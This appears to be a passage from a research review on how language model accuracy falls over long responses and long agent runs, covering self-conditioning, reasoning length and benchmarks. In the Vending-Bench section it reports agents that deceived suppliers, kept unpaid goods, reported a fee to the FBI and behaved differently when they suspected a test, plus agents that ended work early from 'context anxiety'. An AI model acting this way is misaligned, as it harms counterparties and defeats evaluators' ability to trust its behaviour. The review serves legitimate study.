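| Theory-of-Mind Tracking | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 7,900 tokens |
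|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 71% | 28% |
| Constant error rate, from Gemini's first score | – | 72% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 77% | 0% |
| Constant error rate, from GPT-4o's second score | – | – | 36% |

Gemini's scores match a constant error rate almost exactly. GPT-4o solved none of the 100 longest problems, although at a constant error rate its score at 2,000 tokens implies that it would solve about 36.

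Self-conditioning can't explain GPT-4o's result, because a single error made a response fail, and the first error always followed text that was still correct. Ye and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4o's errors on this task and found that 19 were wrong inferences about location changes far back in the text. Later steps may therefore be harder on this task because the relevant event can be further back.

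Their test with a corrected history suggests the same thing. On the largest versions of both tasks, scores still fell in the later segments, so some of the decline occurs without any earlier mistakes.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, used even simpler tasks. In one, the model replaces each letter of a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, so ADBAA becomes BACBB. In the others, it adds long whole numbers or multiplies strings of quantum operators, using a small multiplication table at each position. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

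The researchers measured 19 combinations of model and task, and a constant error rate failed to fit any of them. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped faster than exponentially. Hou and colleagues describe the curve as

P(correct) = exp(−β × N × αᴺ⁻¹)

where N is the number of steps, β is the error rate at the start and α sets how fast the rate grows. When α is 1, this is the ordinary exponential curve. If β is 0.001 and α is 1.01, success is 92% at 50 steps, 77% at 100 and 23% at 200. A constant rate would give 95%, 90% and 82%. Three other formulas with a similar drop fit the data about as well, so the results establish the steep fall but not this particular equation.

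Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Their data, which also count only flawless answers, don't establish this. The curve would look the same if the error rate rose with length for any other reason. One possible reason is that the strings in the prompt grew along with the answers. Mistakes in a model's reasoning before the answer could still contribute, but the paper doesn't determine the mechanism.

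Splitting the work improved accuracy, which wouldn't have happened if the error rate were constant. On the quantum task, Gemini 2.5 Pro got half of its answers right when the strings were about 80 positions long. That length rose to 136 when the model handled each string in two parts, and to 155 with three parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less, partly because it often made mistakes when recombining correct parts.

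### The running-sum study

Sinha and colleagues tested self-conditioning directly by scoring each turn of their running-sum task separately. The task supplies the plan and the values, so it requires no planning or outside knowledge. Seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and had to reply with the new total without writing out their reasoning.

All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even Qwen3 32B, the best of the seven, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99%, it would have made no mistakes in 86% of them. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs continued.

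Models were nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a value or only had to add two numbers, so neither operation was the problem on its own. Accuracy fell slowly when they added given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look up those numbers.

To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them was wrong. They then measured accuracy at a fixed later turn. Because the amount of text stayed the same, any difference in accuracy between a correct history and a faulty one had to come from the errors.

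Both length and earlier errors lowered accuracy. Even with a fully correct history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Larger models lost less accuracy, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B) stayed nearly perfect through turn 100. But adding errors to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 in models of every size, and adding more lowered it further, so greater size did not prevent self-conditioning.

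This is the strongest evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the experiment changed only whether the history was correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is the ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. A hundred turns in one format resemble a hundred examples, and if many of them contain wrong totals, the model is more likely to produce another. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from context, which may be why they were no less affected.

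Gemma 3 12B also stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and a shorter window worked better. This remedy suits a running sum, where only the latest total matters. But hiding old turns shortens the text as well as removing errors, so the result doesn't show which change helped. Asking models to recheck their previous total before each addition had mixed results. Gemma models improved at first, then ran out of room because the checks were so long.

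### Models that reason before each answer

Qwen3's reasoning models did not self-condition: their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. First, reinforcement learning rewards a correct result, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. Second, the software deletes the reasoning from previous turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers.

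Reasoning alone did not stop earlier errors from causing later ones. Gemma 3 models prompted to write out their steps still did worse after a history containing errors. The reasoning in that history was generated by a program and may not resemble what the models would have written.

Reasoning models can also perform worse when the task makes them read a mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Performance typically fell by 10% to 20%. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 18.8%, but GPT-5's only from 87.5% to 81.7%.

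Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be compared step by step, the models' new attempts were closer to the wrong solution than attempts made without seeing it. The running-sum result therefore doesn't mean that reasoning makes a model immune to errors in its context. A model can ignore its old mistakes if it can recompute the answer from the prompt, but these models were told to examine the mistakes.

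### How many steps a model can complete in one turn

Sinha and colleagues define a model's horizon length as the number of steps it can complete with a given chance of success. If whole-response success after t steps is pᵗ, where p is the accuracy of each step, it falls to s when t is

ln(s) / ln(p)

For an 80% chance of success, this gives about 22 steps when p is 99%, 223 when it is 99.9% and 2,231 when it is 99.99%. When accuracy is near perfect, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. A small gain on a test of single steps can therefore make a large difference to long tasks.

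In a separate 2025 experiment, the researchers put many words into one message and asked for the total. They looked for the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

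The values in the last column come from applying the formula in reverse, which assumes a constant error rate. These models all reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six values.

This experiment involves a single response but scores only the final total, so it doesn't show whether mistakes became more common towards the end of the reasoning. A model could also, in principle, add the numbers in parallel instead of one after another. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplication of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel, and reasoning again made a large difference.

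### From separate turns to a single response

The evidence of self-conditioning comes from conversations in which each answer is only a few tokens long. But the model processes both earlier turns and the earlier part of its current response as text that precedes the next token, so a tendency to continue faulty patterns should operate within a response as well as across turns.

In the experiment, each user message also names the next word, which keeps the model on track, while in a long response the model has to keep track of its own place. Software can delete old reasoning between turns, but a model partway through a response normally still has everything it has written in its context. The thinking models' resistance to errors may therefore not extend to a single long answer.

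Amit and colleagues ran a similar experiment within single answers. The model received a DNA sequence and swapped A with T and C with G. The researchers introduced or corrected errors in the earlier letters of the answer, then had the model rewrite a later letter. More earlier errors made that letter less likely to be right. Errors across the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters, and adding errors lowered accuracy more than removing them raised it.

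Amit and colleagues conclude that earlier errors are the main cause of the decline, but their estimates support this better for the later part of an answer than for the beginning. Length had its own effect, 95% of which had appeared by about the 67th letter. The fitted drop with length was 0.50, and was still 0.43 after they accounted for earlier errors. They also estimated the effect of length statistically instead of varying it in the experiment.

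This is the closest existing test of self-conditioning within a response, but its result has another possible explanation. A model copying a long string of four repeating letters probably uses its latest output to find its place in the input. Wrong letters could make it lose its place, and every later letter would then likely be wrong. Earlier errors would still cause later ones, but not because the model was imitating them.

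Evidence from factual writing is less direct. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied long factual answers by Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, unsupported claims were 1.08 times as common after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, they were 1.71 times as common (about 50% versus 29%). The pattern remained when the analysis included only answers with both kinds of claim, so differences in difficulty between subjects don't fully explain it.

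But errors can also cluster because one part of an answer is harder than another, or because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence. Zhao and colleagues found slightly stronger clustering in GPT-4o's biographies, yet making the first sentence false did not lower the accuracy of the rest. Clustering of this size is therefore weak evidence that one error causes the next.

Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to adjust the token probabilities between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the unsupported claims that would have followed directly. However, the original error stayed in the text, and the stronger model's predictions may have supplied better information, so the experiment doesn't show that removing the first error would have prevented the later ones.

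### Recovery from faulty text

A model's earlier errors don't always make its later text worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained language models on Wikipedia and gave them either human text or their own text to continue. If a model's own mistakes made its writing steadily worse, the advantage of starting from human text should have grown with the length of that text. Human text improved the automatic scores by only about 1%, and the gap did not grow as the starting text went from 20 to 60 words. Human raters gave the two kinds of continuation similar quality scores, such as 3.61 and 3.59 out of 5 when the starting text was 60 words long.

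Shuffling the words of the human text did more harm. Continuations scored about 6% lower after 20 shuffled words and 9% lower after 60, but the gap shrank as the model wrote past the shuffled part. The researchers called this self-recovery and suggested that exposure bias had been overestimated.

This history is a reason not to assume that every error leads to more, but it is weak evidence about factual errors in long responses. The automatic scores mostly measured how closely the phrasing resembled human text, and a model could return to fluent grammar while still repeating a wrong date. The texts were also short, perhaps too short to show the gradual build-up of errors that Arora and colleagues later measured in GPT-2 over 512 tokens.

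Newer models can recover from mistakes in reasoning too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took reasoning that had led to a right answer, introduced an error into one step and had the model continue. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases and corrected it in 27%. In the remaining 28%, the error led to a wrong answer. This share was 43% when the responses were sorted in a simpler way, so the exact figure is uncertain.

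An early mistake does more harm when the model defends it in the rest of the response. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers called this pattern hallucination snowballing.

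### Why the biography experiment can also be right

The running-sum study found that earlier errors cause later ones, but the false first sentence in Zhao and colleagues' biographies did no measurable harm. These results are compatible because the experiments differ in at least three ways.

The biographies contained one planted error, whereas a faulty running-sum history could contain dozens. If each error slightly raises the chance of the next, the effect of a single error may be too small to measure. In the formula at the start of this section, with c at 2 percentage points, one error raises the failure rate from 1% to 3%, but twenty raise it to 41%.

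The tasks also depend on earlier text to different degrees. Every new total in a running sum starts from the previous one, so the model has to use its latest answer even if that answer is wrong. The parts of a biography depend on one another much less. Snowballing fits this pattern, because an explanation depends on the answer it is meant to justify.

Finally, the running-sum history repeats one format a hundred times, which may lead the model to treat wrong answers as examples to follow. Sentences in a biography vary in form and subject, so a false date in one doesn't set a clear pattern for the rest.

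Most long responses fall between these cases. A table of calculations is close to the running sum, and a list of unrelated facts is closer to the biography. Self-conditioning is therefore a plausible cause of decline in a long calculation but a less plausible one in a summary, where each claim can be checked against the source. Nobody has measured how much each of the three differences contributes.

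### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would plant errors in single long responses whose steps are equally hard. For example, a model could write 200 short entries, in random order, on separate facts that it gets right equally often when asked about each one alone. Software would replace sentences as the model wrote, so that the preceding text contained no errors, one error, 5% errors or 30% errors, with the same number of tokens in each case. Researchers would then score the next entry at several positions in the response.

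The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Corrected history, later positions | More errors, same position |
|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioning | Accuracy stays level | Accuracy falls |
| Attention dilution or training-length mismatch | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Harder later content | Accuracy stays level | Little change |

More than one cause could operate at once. If so, accuracy would fall in both comparisons, as it did in the smaller running-sum models. Repeating the experiment with entries that build on one another, and again with entries in varied formats, would show under which conditions earlier errors cause later ones.

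The researchers would have to place the errors at random, because natural mistakes cluster around obscure subjects that would cause more mistakes anyway. They should also use mistakes the model has made in other responses, since it might easily recognise an invented one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%, they would need about 2,200 independent responses in each condition. That is practical with an open model, because software can supply the earlier entries and the model only has to write the next one.

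## Whether larger models and reasoning training remove the decline

LeCun argues that the decline follows from writing one token at a time, so neither larger models nor more training can remove it. Others see it as a temporary weakness of models trained mostly on text they didn't write. They expect reinforcement learning that rewards correct final results to remove it, because the model then trains on its own responses, including the faulty ones.

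Suppose a model makes a mistake in the fourth line of a calculation. In reinforcement learning, unlike in teacher forcing, the mistake stays in the response. If the model rechecks the line and fixes it, the response can still earn the reward, so training makes rechecking more likely. Reasoning models trained this way do recheck earlier steps. But a reward for the final result alone doesn't penalise a mistake that leaves the result unchanged, or an answer that breaks the user's instructions.

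In the running-sum study, models that reasoned first could complete far more steps, even though they still wrote one token at a time. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't by itself determine where the decline begins. Models that reason first may still decline at some point, and their reasoning traces are a good place to look for this because they are among the longest texts that models write.

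### Following instructions after long reasoning

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems that range from primary school to competition level. Each problem comes with one to three instructions, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. A program checks whether the response follows the instructions, separately from whether the mathematics is correct. Of 23 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, the best, Qwen3 14B, followed every instruction in 50.7% of its responses. Larger models did not always do better, since Qwen3 4B (44.1%) outperformed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (41.4%).

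Compliance fell as the reasoning got longer in the three models that Fu and colleagues checked for this relationship. This is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes the drop, because harder problems lead to longer reasoning and also had lower compliance. Responses were also limited to 16,384 tokens, and a model that reaches the limit can't add a required closing phrase.

Fu and colleagues therefore made a 1.5-billion-parameter model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. On the primary-school problems, the model followed fewer instructions as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight. The problems stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain the fall. However, the experiment used one very small model and forced it to continue past the point where it would have answered.

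They also gave the same model more reinforcement learning, with different limits on response length. Responses over the limit earned no reward.

| Longest response allowed in training | Every instruction followed | Individual instructions followed | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17.1% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 39.9% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.8% | 36.3% |
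| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |

Longer limits mostly improved the mathematics and reduced compliance, but the differences in compliance are small. The 1,000-token and 8,000-token versions in the first column differ by 20 problems out of 420, and some of that could be chance.

Repeating the instructions after the reasoning, just before the answer, had the largest effect. In Qwen3 32B, full compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compliance rose from 17.1% to 21.7% and correct answers fell from 31.7% to 22.4%.

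Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer, which fits attention dilution. But repeating an instruction also emphasizes it, and Mittal got large gains from a reminder placed before the response began. Repeating the instructions at the start of the reasoning would have shown how much the distance matters. Conflicts between instructions can also cause failures. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that violations fell by 39% when the prompt included advice on reconciling competing demands.

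Training for correct results doesn't fix this weakness and can make it worse. When Fu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen 2.5 7B, its average mathematics score rose from 13.6 to 28.4, but full compliance fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. With a small extra reward for marking off the model's reasoning in the right format, full compliance was 14.5%.

### Harder problems draw longer reasoning

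The same difficulty affects studies of accuracy. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted responses to mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the middle groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 84.4% in its longest group, only a few points below its peak.

These figures pool different problems, so they can show a decline that length didn't cause. For example, a model might get easy problems right 95% of the time in about 2,000 tokens, and hard ones 40% of the time in about 10,000. Its accuracy would appear to fall by 55 points with length, even if longer and shorter responses to the same problem were equally reliable.

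Researchers can avoid this by collecting many responses to each question and comparing them only with each other. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, with 16 responses per question from each of ten models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most models, the shorter responses were still more likely to be right. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that choosing the shortest response to each question gave accuracy up to 34.5 percentage points higher than choosing the longest. However, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) and *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) both report that accuracy on a given problem rises with length up to a point and then drops.

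Even this comparison doesn't show that length causes errors, since errors may also make a response longer. A model that takes a bad approach, runs into a contradiction and starts again will write more than one that chose the right approach at once. To rule this out, researchers have to change the reasoning directly.

### Experiments that change the reasoning

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to reason for different lengths. To compare this with natural variation, they also ranked five responses to each question by length without requesting a particular length. In one task, models read that you have an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant facts about probabilities, and must say how many fruits you have.

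Claude Opus 4's accuracy on this task fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as researchers requested longer reasoning, while OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable. When the question contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest ordinary responses, where no length was set, to 30% in its longest. It did not show this pattern when the researchers set the length. This suggests that much of the link between length and lower accuracy in ordinary responses comes from models writing more when they are already confused.

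The result was similar on logic puzzles, where Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all less accurate in their longer responses when no length was requested. When longer reasoning was requested, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as the requested length increased, while most of o3's changes were within the margin of error. On standard arithmetic problems, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy. Requiring longer reasoning therefore lowers accuracy on some tasks, especially those designed to distract the model, but not on all.

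The written reasoning on the counting task shows one way a response can get worse as it goes on. Models considered the simple answer partway through, then returned to the irrelevant details and ended with a wrong answer.

Instructions to be brief can also help. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), such instructions raised large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points on problems where small models had done better. But without those instructions, the large models' responses to these problems were about as long as the small models' (9.1 steps against 10.5), so length alone doesn't explain why the large models did worse.

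Feng and colleagues took responses with wrong final answers, found branches of reasoning that the model had tried and abandoned, and had the model continue with the branch kept, removed or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuation reached the right answer.

| | Kept | Removed | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
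| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that models don't fully recover from a failed attempt even after they abandon it. This resembles self-conditioning, and it limits the case for learned self-correction, because these models had noticed that the attempt failed. The size of the effect is less certain because all of these responses had ended in a wrong answer, so resuming from an earlier point might have helped no matter which text the researchers removed. Removing equally long stretches of sound reasoning would have tested that possibility.

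More checking didn't reliably help either. In most models, responses with a larger share of review text were less accurate, although the opposite was true for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics. The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted errors better than length did, and how early the first failed branch appeared hardly mattered.

### Why larger models prefer fewer steps

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, explain the rise and fall in accuracy as a trade-off. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but it also adds chances to go wrong. In their theory, accuracy after N steps is proportional to

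[(1 − σ) × (1 − E)]ᴺ

where σ is the chance of setting up a step wrongly and E is the chance of getting its result wrong. E falls as N grows, because each step covers less of the problem, so accuracy is highest at a length in between.

A small GPT-2 model was trained to carry out 24 additions in chains of different lengths. The last row of the table is calculated from the accuracy, assuming that every step in a chain is equally reliable.

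| Steps in the chain | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 68% |
| Implied error rate per step | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Each step in the longest chain is a single addition, so the theory predicts that this chain will have the lowest error rate per step. Its implied rate is instead twice that of the five-step chain. Something about the longer chain seems to have made each step less reliable, but the experiment scored only final answers, so it doesn't show which steps went wrong.

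When Wu, Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, the model increasingly chose the five-step chain. The results improved because the model avoided long chains, so they don't show that training makes long chains reliable.

On difficult competition problems, the most accurate solution length fell from 14 steps for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 steps for one with 72 billion. The larger model's longest solutions were still up to 40 percentage points less accurate than its solutions of the best length, though part of that gap comes from picking the best length after seeing the scores. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts that more capable models need shorter chains of thought, and points out that Wu, Wang and colleagues' theory depends on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty.

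There is some evidence that larger models tolerate unnecessary steps better. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), extra steps on easy arithmetic greatly reduced the accuracy of models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, while models with 14 and 32 billion stayed fairly stable.

*Critical Thinking* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning tended to write longer chains of reasoning and to be more accurate. Whether longer reasoning helps depends on what the training rewards. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning did not clearly help a model trained with standard reinforcement learning, but it did help one whose training also rewarded the reasoning itself. That model did best with chains of only 35 to 40 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about long outputs.

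### Less consistent errors

Long reasoning can also change the kind of errors a model makes without making them more frequent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models answer each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If a model always picks the same wrong option, its error is bias, but if it picks different options each time, much of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of error due to variance.

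The responses to each question were divided at the median length to control for difficulty. For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on a set of graduate-level science questions, incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, while accuracy was about the same. Feng and colleagues also found no overall link between length and accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions of this kind. The link between length and accuracy in other models may therefore not hold for every strong model.

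Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in all the models but Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall and were more consistent on easy questions, but their remaining errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent.

In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues used teacher forcing to train small models to write out the steps of a numerical search for a function's lowest point, then tracked errors step by step. When the models continued from their own steps, incoherence rose along the sequence at every model size. Larger models got closer to the right answer, but greater size reduced bias faster than variance. These models had no reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether it would have stopped the rise.

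### Long outputs from current models

Most of the models above date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models often produce very long outputs, but few tests record where in those outputs the errors occur. Rajendhran and colleagues, for example, scored each story as a whole.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests whether models can search a long list for a sequence that meets a logical condition. Models failed mainly because they ran out of output tokens, and GPT-5.4 did better with a higher limit. Claude Opus 4.6 retried five problems it had not finished, with a limit of 64,000 tokens instead of 16,000. It ran out again on some, and on others wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens before declining to answer. Some open models found the right place in the list, expressed uncertainty and then kept repeating one line. That is a decline within a response, but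 the paper doesn't report how often it happened.

Models can also reason at length and fail without reaching the output limit. *OEIS-Equiv* (2026) tested whether models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, could prove that pieces of code are equivalent. Their median outputs ranged from 60,800 to 114,000 tokens. Most outputs ended before the limit, and nearly all failed. Even on 21 tasks with one-line proofs, the medians ranged from 36,700 to 71,000 tokens. The models may have failed because they never found a workable idea, so these results don't show that their reasoning got worse as it went on.

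*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested open models that were forced to keep writing for 16,000 tokens. With most of the common methods for choosing the next token, 95% to 100% of outputs ended in a repeating loop. No setting produced healthy text more than 31% of the time. These results show what can happen when software prevents a model from stopping, which it rarely does during an ordinary response.

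Copying tests show that length alone is not always the problem. Kutomanov reports that Guo and colleagues found leading models copy random strings almost perfectly but fail on long runs of one character. Asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in another. Nothing in a long run marks the model's place, so it has no way to track how much it has copied. Kutomanov also reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model in another test, reproduced contract passages exactly only 56% of the time.

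Errors don't always cluster at the end of a long task. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tests models on a guessing game played over many rounds. Five leading models gave wrong answers in at most 3.5% of rounds, while Claude Opus 5's rate ranged from 3.3% to 20.8%. When a wrong answer lost the game for one of these five, it came on average between about a quarter and just over half of the way through the allowed rounds. But each round needs only one short judgement, so the game is a poor substitute for a single long response.

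Amit and colleagues provide the broadest direct evidence. They tested more than 50 models on tasks that each required one long answer, which a program checked. According to Kutomanov's summary of their results, accuracy was higher at the beginning of an answer than at the end. When 15% of the preceding entries were wrong, only about half of the following entries were right.

On simple repeated steps, reasoning has therefore delayed the decline to much greater lengths but not removed it, as GPT-5's running sums show. For factual prose and for instructions that apply at set points in a document, there appear to be no published error rates by position for the leading models of late 2026, so we don't know whether their long responses still get worse toward the end.

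## Evaluating agents whose runs are long

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then chooses its next action. One task can take thousands of these steps. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its actions and their results.

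A trajectory contains many responses, so anything that lowers quality within a response can also affect an agent. But an agent gets information it did not write. If it introduces a bug and then runs the program, the error message shows that something is wrong. A model writing a single response usually has only the prompt and its own text to check against.

When an agent's context gets too long, the harness (the software that runs the loop) may drop the oldest messages, replace them with a summary, or clear everything and start again from notes. The agent may have no more text in its context at step 3,000 than at step 300, so researchers have to record position in the run and length of the context separately. A summary can remove an early mistake, but it can also restate the mistake as fact and leave out the evidence against it.

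An agent's actions also change things outside the context. An email stays sent and a deleted file stays deleted, even after the messages about them have dropped out of the context. Clearing the context therefore doesn't undo an early mistake if its effects remain in the agent's files.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a long task made of easy steps. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. It ordered goods by email, restocked the machine and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The model could see only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it could save notes. Nine models made five runs each.

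Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

Most breakdowns began with the same small mistake. An email gave the expected delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods had arrived that morning. When it tried to restock the machine, it got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents drew the wrong conclusion. In one run, Claude declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini typed its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them ran. Recovery was rare, though in one run Gemini 2.0 Flash started selling again after noticing the date on an old email. Outside information can correct a mistake, but only if the model interprets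 it correctly.

Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the breakdowns came from the context filling up. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average after the 30,000-token window was full, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days. The correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17 across the nine models, but it rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its window filled.

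The timing is better evidence than the correlation. Once the window is full, the amount of text in it stays the same, so growing text can't explain a breakdown weeks later. Lost information could explain it, because the oldest messages drop out. But if lost information were the cause, a larger window should have helped, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with 30,000 or 10,000.

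### The current version of the test

A run of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* covers a full simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. Few other tests are as long. A slide from the company, published by AI Engineer (2026), lists 2,000 turns for this benchmark and 175 or fewer for the others.

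The best models no longer break down on this task. GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' ranking with an average of $15,515. The company reports that the top models use tools at a steady rate all year, with "no signs of performance degradation".

Steady tool use doesn't show that an agent's decisions are as good in December as in January, though. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, so an agent could negotiate slightly worse prices every month and still make a profit.

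The final balance can also hide bad behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for, which can only raise its balance. A model may also realise it is in a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper about the benchmark and suspected that supplier failures and complaints were staged. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth. The same model might have made different decisions in a real business.

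### Agents that cut work short

In an engineering post on agents that build software for hours, Anthropic describes models that start to wrap up their work as they near what they believe is their context limit. Engineers call this "context anxiety". It was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and summarising the earlier conversation wasn't enough to prevent it, so the engineers cleared the context and gave a fresh agent a written handover with the state of the work and the next steps. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't behave this way, so they dropped the resets and let it work in one continuous session with automatic summaries.

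The coding company Cognition saw the same behaviour when it rebuilt its agent, Devin, on Sonnet 4.5. *The model that learned to worry* reports that the model gave precise figures for its remaining tokens that were consistently too low. *Lost in Context* found that reasoning models sometimes give up on problems they could solve, partly because they misjudge how many tokens the work will take. This misjudgment resembles the inaccurate word counts models gave in the LIFEBENCH tests.

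A weak ending can therefore come from an agent's false belief about how much room it has left. Evaluators could test for this by giving copies of an agent the same history and changing only the stated limit. If the copy with the higher limit finishes the job properly, the length of the history isn't the main problem. Anthropic's and Cognition's accounts don't include this comparison because they describe engineering work, not controlled experiments.

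### The same tasks with and without resets

Most benchmarks give the agent a fresh session for every task, but people often use one session for many tasks. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by running the same tasks both ways and scoring them the same way, so task difficulty did not affect the comparison.

One set of tasks came from GAIA2, in which an agent works as a personal assistant on a simulated smartphone, with up to 20 tasks in a session. The other came from SWE-Bench Pro, in which the agent fixes problems in real software projects, with up to 40 tasks in a session. The conversation and the agent's own files carried over from one software task to the next, but each task started from the correct version of the project's code.

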